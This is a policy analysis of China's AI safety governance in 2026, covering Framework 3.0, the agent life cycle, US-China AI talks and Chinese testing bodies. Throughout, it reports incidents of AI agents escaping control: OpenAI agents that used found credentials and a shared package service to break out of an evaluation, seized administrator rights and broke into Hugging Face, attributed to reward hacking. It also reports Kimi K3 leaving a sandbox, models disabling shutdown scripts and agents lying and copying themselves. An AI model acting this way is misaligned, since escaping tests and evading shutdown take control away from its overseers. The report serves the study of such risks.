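When an organisation stops using an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. Otherwise, the hospital might cancel its contract without realising that an active password still allowed purchases in its name. Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity body, counts abandoned identities and dormant credentials among the main risks of agents. Other agents might find and use them. In the attack on Hugging Face, the OpenAI agents got in with working login details they had found.

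#### What the life cycle can do against escape

OhmyNews concludes that China has redefined agents as members of an organisation instead of tools, and shifted the focus of governance from the model to the actor. The first claim goes too far, because the penalties that deter an employee from misusing a hospital's money, such as dismissal or prison, don't work on an agent. The controls on an agent work only if the people around it apply them, so responsibility has to stay with a company or a user. Huxiu considers responsibility the least developed part of the emerging Chinese system.

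The second half of the conclusion is sounder, because permissions and approvals depend on what an agent does. Most of these measures are also standard practice in computer security, and a hospital would want them even if AI agents always followed instructions. They are still relevant to escape. The OpenAI agents got out through a shared package service that let them exchange messages and had a route to the internet. Stricter limits on access might have closed that route or at least slowed the agents. But the agents also stole administrator rights, and access rules give little protection once an agent can rewrite them.

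The larger limitation is timing. The life cycle, which runs from design to deactivation, assumes that someone wants to put an agent to work, but in July the danger arose during an evaluation, before any deployment. For Appendix 2 to cover such a case, a laboratory would have to treat agents under test as seriously as agents in a hospital, with their own identities, restricted access and a person who must approve unusual actions.

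### Ideology, export controls and the first task

Framework 3.0 lists loss of control alongside many dangers that an American or European list would omit. According to OhmyNews, these include illegal information that threatens ideological security, cognitive warfare, information cocoons, damage to cultural diversity and limits on China's carbon goals. The first three were already in the 2024 edition, so the new material on deception and shutdown did not replace the older political concerns.

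The framework lists foreign export controls as a separate entry among the inherent risks. TC260 writes that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and unilateral measures to create barriers to development and maliciously cut AI supply chains, which could interrupt supplies of chips, software, tools and services. The classification is odd because an export ban is a foreign government's decision rather than a fault in the technology, such as a model disabling its shutdown script. TC260 presumably put the entry with computing equipment because that is where Chinese companies feel the effect.

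TC260 had already made the same complaint in 2024, although OhmyNews considers this clause the most notable in the framework. Appendix 3, on trustworthy AI, is more revealing. The Korean article says it includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The 2025 version of the appendix put loss of control first. A rule about choosing between China and the United States has nothing to do with whether an AI system is trustworthy, so its inclusion suggests that the drafters also had foreign governments in mind.

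The article argues that the United States sees AI risk as technology escaping human control, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society. This contrast helps explain the concerns about ideological security and cognitive warfare, but it does not fit the box on shutdown scripts, where a user loses control of a program after telling it to stop. Chinese drafters evidently worry about both kinds of risk, and they include both in one document without ranking them.

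The framework ranks safety against growth, at least in words. Its principles open by making the promotion of AI innovation the "first task" (第一要务), echoing the Party's slogan that development is the first task of its rule. The same sentence makes preventing risks the "starting point and end point" (出发点和落脚点) of the work, so a literal reader could argue about which ranks higher. The passage dates from the 2024 edition, so it doesn't show a change in priorities in 2026. TC260 kept the earlier order of priorities while adding much graver dangers to the framework.

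The regulatory sandbox is an example of what treating innovation as the first task can mean in practice. It is a legal arrangement that lets a company try out a product under official supervision with more room for mistakes, unlike the technical sandbox that a laboratory uses to isolate an agent. OhmyNews reports that the framework has entry criteria for different fields and conditions for exempting participants from liability. Such an exemption could improve safety if it encourages companies to report an agent's misbehaviour early, but it could also let them leave others to bear the harm. Which effect is stronger would depend on the conditions, particularly whether a company must report failures to keep its exemption.

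### A yardstick for regulators

Framework 3.0 sets no penalties, and those who wrote it have no power to make law. Two days after its release, an interviewer on state television asked how companies would come to act on a document that is only guidance.

Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, answered that the framework is not compulsory but gives regulators a "yardstick" (标尺). In the interview that 陈 published, he added that companies should therefore follow it on their own initiative, and that those that did would win more trust from consumers and users.

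The argument depends on powers that regulators already have under other rules. Suppose a hospital retires its purchasing agent but leaves the agent's password active, and a thief uses it to order drugs. An official would ask whether the seller had met its existing duties on network and data security, rather than fine it for violating Framework 3.0, but could cite the framework as a public description of reasonable care. Mondaq already warns companies that neglecting least privilege, credential isolation or audit logs can bring administrative and civil liability. After September 2026, a company would find it harder to claim that it had never been told to withdraw an old agent's credentials.

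Only some parts of the framework are specific enough to measure compliance. An inspector can check whether each agent has an identity, whether payments above a limit wait for approval and whether a retired agent can still log in. Nobody can measure in the same way whether a company has been vigilant about recursive self-improvement. The demand that AI remain under human control at all times becomes measurable only after someone specifies a test, such as whether an operator can stop the system within a given time.

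Such tests were not yet routine for deception and resistance to shutdown. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC centre that helped draft the framework, said that regular professional testing urgently needed to fill gaps on contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Guardrail testing could include resistance to shutdown, but he did not single it out. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Li spoke of it as already built. The two accounts are compatible if the system exists but some of the tests it needs do not.

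Wen's argument also concerns what regulators can do, and he is a legal scholar, not a regulator. An agency whose first task is to promote AI may not use the yardstick, especially when a popular product falls short, or may use it selectively. The CAC would probably contact a company with a strict password policy whose agent posts forbidden political content sooner than a company with a lax policy whose agent does not.

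The criticism that Framework 3.0 is declaratory is therefore correct about its legal form, since the text by itself creates no duty, spending or cost. It is also largely correct about recursive self-improvement, because no official could enforce the framework's warning on that subject. The criticism is weakest for Appendix 2, because companies that sell agents in China have practical reasons to comply before any law requires it. Later that autumn, the foreign ministry cited the framework as a sign that China was serious about AI risk. The parts on passwords, permissions and approvals best supported that claim, though they would attract the least attention abroad.

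## China's reply to calls to slow AI, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, two days before TC260 released Framework 3.0, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that independent monitors work inside AI companies and that the companies coordinate how fast they advance. He also called for countries including China to join a "worldwide pacing of the frontier". According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), he still supported export controls on advanced chips and wanted to keep democracies' lead in AI over autocracies "as large as possible".

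The American government did not back the plan. According to ETV Bharat, President Donald Trump called the warnings about AI a "global warming scam" on 14 September and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Beijing was therefore answering a company and could turn the plan down without rejecting an offer from Washington, so its refusal is less informative than the rejection of a draft treaty would have been.

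### Two editorials and two ministry statements

The nationalist *Global Times* replied first, in an editorial on 13 September that described Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI with technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". The next day *China Daily*, the state's English-language newspaper, wrote more ironically that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were making a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

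Editorials in these papers show which arguments the Party is willing to print, but they do not commit any ministry to anything. Both papers also complained that the Americans were leaving China out. *China Daily* wrote, as quoted by CNA, that a safety framework "that excludes China is not quite global". That objection would be much weaker if Chinese officials helped write the rules.

The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who speaks for the government, was more restrained. At a routine briefing on 14 September, he warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development. The word "fearmongering" suggests the ministry thought the Americans were exaggerating the danger, perhaps for their own ends.

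The ministry's tone had changed a day later. In a statement on its website, Guo noted the remarks of "some in the US AI industry" without attacking them. He said AI was developing at "an incredible speed", which made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could develop effective solutions alone, and cited Framework 3.0 among China's efforts.

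Guo's sentence about control closely follows one in Xi's July speech in Shanghai, which also linked faster progress in AI to the need for better measures against loss of control. Guo also borrowed Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks". His statement is therefore poor evidence that Amodei's warning had changed anyone's mind in Beijing. It does show that within two months the ministry was using Xi's wording to answer foreign reporters. Guo did not describe a particular accident or announce a new measure. In his two reported statements, he did not say whether China would ever accept a limit on the speed of development.

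### Refusing this plan and refusing any limit

An official who fully believed TC260's loss-of-control scenario could still have refused Amodei's plan, because it asked Chinese companies to slow down while their American rivals kept their lead and the United States kept its restrictions on chip sales. Lian Jye Su of the technology research group Omdia described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not jeopardise after years of narrowing the gap. According to The News International, some analysts already consider the chip controls a kind of pacing that the United States forces on China alone.

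Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. Framework 3.0 supports Wagner on the dangers, since it covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks by frontier models and recursive self-improvement. There is less agreement about remedies. China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed putting monitors inside companies. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

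Self-interest does not fully explain the hostility of the editorials. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, China would gain, which is one of Trump's arguments against restricting AI. A government that cared only about its position might have welcomed an American slowdown and kept quiet about its own companies. The editorials may have been mainly a reaction to the chip controls and to the prospect of competitors writing the rules. They may also have been meant to avoid the question of whether Chinese laboratories should slow down too.

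If China refused any limit at all, that would be stronger evidence about its priorities. Suppose Washington offered to cap the largest training runs in both countries, with inspections on both sides, an end to the chip controls and no condition about who stays ahead. If China refused, resentment of American terms would no longer be a good explanation. It would be more likely that officials valued growth over protection from loss of control, or trusted standards and testing to contain the danger.

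China could refuse even an equal cap for reasons other than doubting the risk of loss of control. A country that is behind may dislike an equal cap because it would preserve the gap, and either side may doubt that inspectors could find a secret training run. If Chinese officials refused every limit, that would show how they rank preventing loss of control among their aims, but they could give it low priority and still believe the risk is real. Amodei's plan did not test this, because it tied the limit to China's position in the race.

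### What China has offered instead

China's alternatives would bring in many more countries, but none would make a company develop AI more slowly. The Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025. Most of the plan's 13 points are about spreading AI through infrastructure, data, industrial use, open-source cooperation and help for developing countries.

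One point, on safety, calls on countries to assess risks promptly, grade and test AI systems, share information about threats, prepare emergency responses and make AI easier to explain. These measures could all help against a model that deceives its operators or escapes from a test. But the plan does not mention loss of control, and as an appeal to other governments it binds nobody, including Chinese companies.

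China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference, a year before Xi announced that it had been set up. Chinese officials have presented it as a way to share technology with poorer countries and align national strategies, rules and technical standards. Shared standards could matter for loss of control if, for example, members agreed on a common test of whether an agent obeys an order to shut down. The officials' description does not include any power to inspect laboratories, and the practical help Xi promised in the same speech was for training and weather warnings.

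The third alternative is a leading role for the United Nations, a proposal Guo repeated on 15 September. The UN already does some work on loss of control, such as its scientific panel's brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face. Such a panel can explain a danger to governments, but it has no power to make developers address it.

A binding UN agreement would also need the United States. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Beijing can therefore recommend UN rules with little risk of soon having to obey them. But TC260 had already called for an AI governance institution within the UN in 2024, so the recommendation was not a tactic invented for this dispute.

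### The dialogue with the United States

China did accept direct talks with the American government. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, dates the agreement to Trump's visit to Beijing in May, four months before Amodei's proposal. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Infostart, reports that the Americans proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Xinhua published few details about the discussion of AI.

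The Chinese account of the summit later that week described cooperation in general terms. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue that would meet again by November.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese foreign ministry called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said that both leaders had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence" as the term for the technologies concerned.

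Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, whereas researchers use it for systems far more capable than people, whose escape from human control many of them fear most. The American name for the talks is therefore weak evidence that they were about such systems. China's plainer name does not show that its officials wanted to leave those systems out.

#### What would trigger an alert

Neither government has said publicly which incidents would require an alert. Paul Triolo, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. That trigger would make loss of control a direct concern of the channel, because it would cover agents that had broken out of a test.

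Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for telling the other country, and probably some technical staff. TC260's 2025 emergency guide gives China part of this reporting system, but it is not binding and does not clearly cover a model that copies itself. Chinese regulators would have to fill those gaps before they could reliably warn Washington of such a case.

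Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. This threshold would be easier to agree on, but it might exclude an agent that escaped but did no damage. The countries would then not hear about some near misses that could help them prevent disasters.

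An agreed threshold would also reduce the danger that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche raised this concern in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, comparing the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese officials might well have suspected American intelligence. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents were responsible, so even an honest government might have had nothing to report at first.

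Using the channel would be better evidence of Chinese concern than agreeing to create it, because Beijing would have to tell its main rival that a Chinese model had done something dangerous, and might reveal what the model could do. Triolo thought whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Both governments have the same incentive to stay silent, so silence from Beijing alone would not show that China cared less.

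### What the November exchange produced

Describing the American agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject. The omission counts somewhat against the view that China is the side pressing for human control, although Chinese summaries of such talks are often short.

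Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including those on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the atmosphere as unusually warm but reports no major breakthrough.

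| Result | Who reported it | What remained open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More cooperation on AI | The Chinese government's summary | The form of the cooperation |
| AI should remain under human control | Xinhua, quoting what Xi told Trump | Any measure to achieve it |
| Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in a television interview | Which operations count as "major", and how much human involvement is enough |
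| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump, at a press briefing | Their content and timing, and how they would apply |

Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", in the English wording of Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He had presented human control as a principle to the world for years, and now he raised it directly with the American president. He did not specify what either country should do about it.

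The most concrete result was the understanding on military AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included it. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House had published that commitment. The new understanding also covers other weapons, but it is harder to hold either government to it because only Bessent has described it.

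The military understanding also addresses only part of the loss-of-control problem. It restricts commanders who might hand too much of a decision to a machine under the pressure of war. It would do little about a civilian agent that escapes from a laboratory, or a military system that ignores its operator, because a rule about who gives orders works only if the system obeys them.

Trump's "joint guardrails" are even harder to assess. On 20 November, a day after rejecting "globalist regulation" in his summit speech, he said that he and Xi would create them together. Trump may see no contradiction, because a deal between two presidents is not a global rule. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports no further details. The public evidence that Xi agreed is Trump's own account, so the announcement is a poor guide to what China would accept.

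Press accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not describe a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the two presidents' conversation was the exchange promised for November or whether specialists also met. Two days before the summit, neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would count as a reportable incident. The results announced afterwards included neither detail.

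Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, had argued that September's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. November's results fit that view, and neither side publicly agreed to any slowdown. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

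## Whether institutions, money and developers have followed the documents

In the autumn of 2026, Xi told Trump that AI must be kept under human control, a principle China had promoted since 2023. Acting on it requires people who can test models, money to pay them, developers who use the results, and regulators willing to stop a product. The public evidence on these is more limited than the official texts, and much of it dates from 2025.

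### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The nearest thing China has to a national AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025 at a side event of an AI summit in Paris. Its supporters called it China's version of the institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023, which test advanced models. CnAISDA gives its own purpose as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with research institutions abroad, as quoted in DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*

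The Chinese name means "network", which is more accurate than "association". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a coalition of universities, government-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. Tsinghua University provides the address and telephone number. Other members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. CCID, an industrial research centre that had done little on AI policy, is a less obvious member. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may help with administration or speak for industrial development among so many people worried about safety.

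Several of the network's leaders have warned about AI in stronger terms than the official texts use. Andrew Yao told the 2024 Shanghai AI conference that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been the network's main public spokesperson. These connections help the network reach officials but give it no authority over developers.

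In 2024 several groups were competing to become China's AI safety institute. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. With a network, the government did not have to choose one of these groups, but no single body became responsible for knowing whether Chinese models were safe.

CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no separate budget and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 article based on the paper by Singer and colleagues. It would presumably have made the website a priority if it had wanted to influence Chinese developers. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

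CnAISDA's output has mostly been events. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, it hosted the first plenary there on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, and the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about AI and weapons of mass destruction. Other panels covered the risks of AI agents and ways to verify compliance with agreements. AI Frontiers concluded that CnAISDA was not yet able to do significant research, testing or policy work independently. Its diplomacy also faces obstacles. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy on a trade blacklist, which may discourage American researchers from working with the academy.

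Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. CnAISDA's makeup is consistent with that aim, since it has diplomats and scientists but no laboratory. But China could have joined those discussions without making catastrophic risk a central subject of CnAISDA's work. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier, and neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's focus on catastrophic risk may reflect the priorities of the scientists who built the network more than those of the officials who approved it.

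### Who tests Chinese models

Some members of the network do test models. Singer and colleagues name CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy, whose tests cover outputs ranging from answers that might harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of the tests sometimes unclear. Zeng also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which acts as a safety institute for the city. In February 2026 the institute released a benchmark with categories for risky behaviour by autonomous agents and for catastrophic and existential risks. Its researchers tested more than twenty leading models with it and found widespread weaknesses.

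State-backed bodies therefore do test for dangers close to loss of control. These tests are research or services that companies can choose to use, though, and the review that a company must pass before launch still concentrates on content. CAICT, for instance, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The scale of the task is also daunting. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China, a figure cited by Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

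Official testing bodies became more involved in 2026. Concordia AI describes a group chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency response centre, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates information security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. The group is better placed than CnAISDA to turn research into routine testing, because its leaders include people from organisations that already examine technology for the state.

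In May the emergency response centre announced a programme of AI cybersecurity testing under the guidance of the CAC and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). Such testing can find weaknesses that an escaping model might use, but it can also stay within the traditional work of protecting systems from human attackers. A state-affiliated think tank also focused on cybersecurity when it tested whether coding models had enough safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Most did not, Concordia AI reports. This focus on misuse matched the think tank's earlier ranking of loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

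### Money

Public spending on loss-of-control research is hard to establish. The Third Plenum clause, the paragraph on risk in the 2025 study-session readout and Framework 3.0 commit no funds to it. AI Frontiers gives no national total for frontier safety research. Concordia AI discussed AI safety funding in its newsletter of 15 October 2026.

The state may spend money on loss of control even though CnAISDA has no budget. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, tested whether agents copy themselves, and presumably paid for the researchers and computers from its general funds. Even a detailed public budget would not list such work under loss of control.

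Support for the AI industry is much easier to see. Local governments offer AI businesses funding and lower rents, according to The News International, and Xi's 2025 study-session speech promised help through taxes, procurement and finance. He made no similar promise to people who test models for dangerous behaviour. This is good evidence that growth gets priority in public spending, but weaker evidence that officials neglect safety, because even a serious testing programme would cost far less than building an industry.

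### What developers promised and published

In December 2024 an industry alliance under CAICT published safety commitments by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The commitments closely resembled those that developers from several countries had made at an AI summit in Seoul earlier that year. Singer, quoted by China Media Project, sees "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and the United States.

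The Seoul commitments are a discouraging precedent. AI Frontiers found that compliance was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, companies renewed the Chinese commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek, China's best-known model developer, did not sign. AI Frontiers does not explain why, and the missing signature is weak evidence that the company has changed its mind.

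At the same conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published more detailed work. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework sets out how to monitor and manage the risks of advanced systems. They also used the framework to test Chinese and foreign models and published the results. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to strategic deception, autonomous research by AI, or help with weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the risks and methods now resembled those in British and American tests.

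A laboratory can publish bad results about other organisations' models without losing customers, but a company that sells models will find it harder to let such results delay a release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, looked for published rules on such decisions by comparing eight developers' policies, dated up to September 2025, with the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI. The comparison covers who decides whether to release a model, who can challenge the decision, who audits the process and who oversees it. The institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had one, although Meta's and xAI's did not mention audits.

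The comparison measures what companies have disclosed, so it can miss work done in private. Z.ai had 20 to 30 technical staff on safety, in three teams that preferred not to disclose their missions. Its written policy was to promptly tell a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. OpenAI had no written requirement to tell any outside body in that situation. A Chinese regulator might therefore learn about a dangerous model from Z.ai without the public hearing of it.

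Alibaba has disclosed more about its methods. In April 2025 it published a safety report with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, describing simulated attacks on its models, filters for questions and answers, and a library of approved replies to common queries. AI Safety in China called this rare transparency, but found that the measures were mostly meant to comply with Chinese rules and that the report did not discuss catastrophic risks. The Standardization Institute is now helping to draft the mandatory agent standard. The report is a small reason to expect that standard to be narrow, although the report predates national concern about agents.

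Neither AI Frontiers nor the Future of Life Institute's comparison identifies a Chinese company that publishes loss-of-control evaluations of its own models, though such companies may exist. According to Thorbecke, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that Western observers underestimate Chinese progress on recursive self-improvement partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. Observers could also be missing Chinese tests for loss of control for the same reason.

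Companies seem to have become more active on safety by the autumn of 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Concordia AI's newsletters covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking by agents. ByteDance's department may spend most of its time on content. The DeepSeek work is the most relevant to loss of control, since OpenAI attributed the July break-in to reward hacking.

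Concordia AI's own platform, which evaluates the safety of advanced models independently of their developers, has produced less encouraging results. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise could come from changes in method, since the platform had just been updated. Greater capability can also raise a risk index even if a developer has not become more careless. The stagnation is more troubling, because it suggests that developers have so far worked on problems that customers and regulators already ask about.

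Some industry leaders doubt that Chinese companies face the danger yet. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American developers discuss. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks, though he accepted the need for balance. An executive who believes this has little reason to pay for stronger controls now. But in experiments, agents running on Chinese models have lied or copied themselves, which suggests that he is at least partly wrong.

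### Penalties and delays

The public record of enforcement is clearest on content. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), a news digest and so a weaker source than the official notice it describes, reports that the CAC penalised three platforms on 29 April 2026 for breaking rules on labelling AI content. One was CapCut, ByteDance's video editor. The CAC had published its draft labelling rules in September 2024, about 19 months before these penalties.

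| Concern | What the state did | Effect on companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot content | Wrote rules on generative AI in 2023 | Companies delayed launches for months |
| Labels on AI content | Penalised three platforms in April 2026 | Penalties |
| Foreign ownership | Blocked the purchase of Manus in 2026 | The parties had to undo the deal |
| Children's attachment to chatbots | Banned AI partners for minors in 2026 | Companies lost a permitted use |
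| Loss of control | Issued agent guidelines and began drafting a standard in 2026 | No new legal duty until the standard takes effect |

CNA cited the 2023 wait for chatbot rules as its example of China's willingness to delay AI. It mentions no model that regulators delayed, recalled or penalised over loss of control. The staged release of GLM-5.3 is closer to a delay, but a developer can stage a release for safety, to manage demand for computing power, or both.

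Differences in enforcement partly reflect how easy a breach is to detect. Anyone who watches a video can see that a label is missing, but a model's attempt to avoid shutdown may appear only in a company's internal tests, and the company has little reason to publicise the results. The absence of penalties in 2026 is especially weak evidence of how the agent standard will be enforced, because the standard is not due to be finished until around the end of 2027.

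### The Kimi K3 test

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai. In August Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity research company, said that the model had got out of a sandbox during a test. Frontier used sandbox software that the UK AI Security Institute makes freely available, according to the Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). The institute did not run the test, though Reuters described the sandbox as a "UK AI Security Institute testing sandbox".

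The institute said that its tool had no "inherent vulnerability" and that Frontier's configuration had caused the problems. It also said that Frontier had provided no evidence or further detail to support its claims. Frontier said that K3 found a way out but, unlike American models in earlier incidents, did not try to break into other companies' websites. Moonshot did not immediately comment to Bloomberg and did not respond to Reuters.

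A configuration error would explain how the model could leave the sandbox, but not why it did. The model may have been following its instructions by the easiest route, or it may have ignored a clear limit. Without a record of the test, nobody outside Frontier can tell which happened. The case is therefore much weaker evidence of a model escaping control than the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI confirmed.

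Frontier's founder, Yaron Singer, concluded that K3 lacked guardrails and was therefore "a very good hacking model". Government tests support his claim about guardrails better than his claim about hacking ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But in a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

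The British and American institutes published that assessment a week after K3's release. They tested how well K3 could attack when instructed to, and they report no escape. They would need a different experiment to test whether K3 would leave an environment without permission.

News accounts of the Frontier test mention no response from a Chinese regulator. Chinese officials said more about OpenAI. The Ministry of State Security warned that people's phones and computers might be the next target once an AI "breaks out of jail" (translation edited by Sinocism). The September warning by Wang Lihong of the CAC mentions sandboxes, which could apply to K3, but it also mentions attacks on real systems, which fits the OpenAI agents better.

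Officials may have paid more attention to American failures because they find them more convenient to discuss. The reason may equally be that K3's escape was disputed and caused no reported damage. A careful regulator might have asked Moonshot to repeat the test before commenting publicly.

A recall would have been difficult in any case. The agent guidelines mention product recalls, but by the time of the report Moonshot had released the model's weights, the numerical parameters people need to run it on their own machines, and a company cannot reliably withdraw copies that others have downloaded. China introduced new AI export controls in the autumn, but according to Concordia AI's newsletter of 29 October, they did not mean the end of open-weight models. The same issue reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. If those limits apply only to Moonshot's own service, they will not affect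 downloaded copies. Wherever they apply, they address misuse more directly than escape.

### How analysts interpret the record

Brian Tse and Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI see substantial common ground between China and the United States. Tse's claim is about experts, and the Shanghai laboratory's work supports it well, because researchers in rival countries chose similar risks and even shared software. Wagner's claim extends to the Chinese government, and Framework 3.0 is better evidence for that. Concordia AI helped write the Shanghai framework and brings Chinese and foreign specialists together, so its staff know the field well but also have a professional interest in cooperation. They do publish unwelcome findings, such as the lack of progress on loss of control.

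Their view would look weaker if experts kept agreeing without affecting policy. An agent standard that covered data leaks and hacking but omitted human intervention would count against Wagner. So would China refusing to discuss loss-of-control tests with American specialists even if no one demanded that it slow development or accept chip controls. Neither would refute Tse, who could reply that officials had ignored what the experts agreed on.

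Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese regulation as a series of steps. Beijing has had an algorithm register since 2022, and in 2026 it began to move from regulating what AI generates to regulating what it does. On this view, the lack of a binding rule on loss of control in one year is weak evidence about whether there will be one the next. The labelling rules, for example, went from proposal to enforceable rules within two years. Wang's account would be less convincing if the agent standard were years late or set no limits on what agents may do by themselves.

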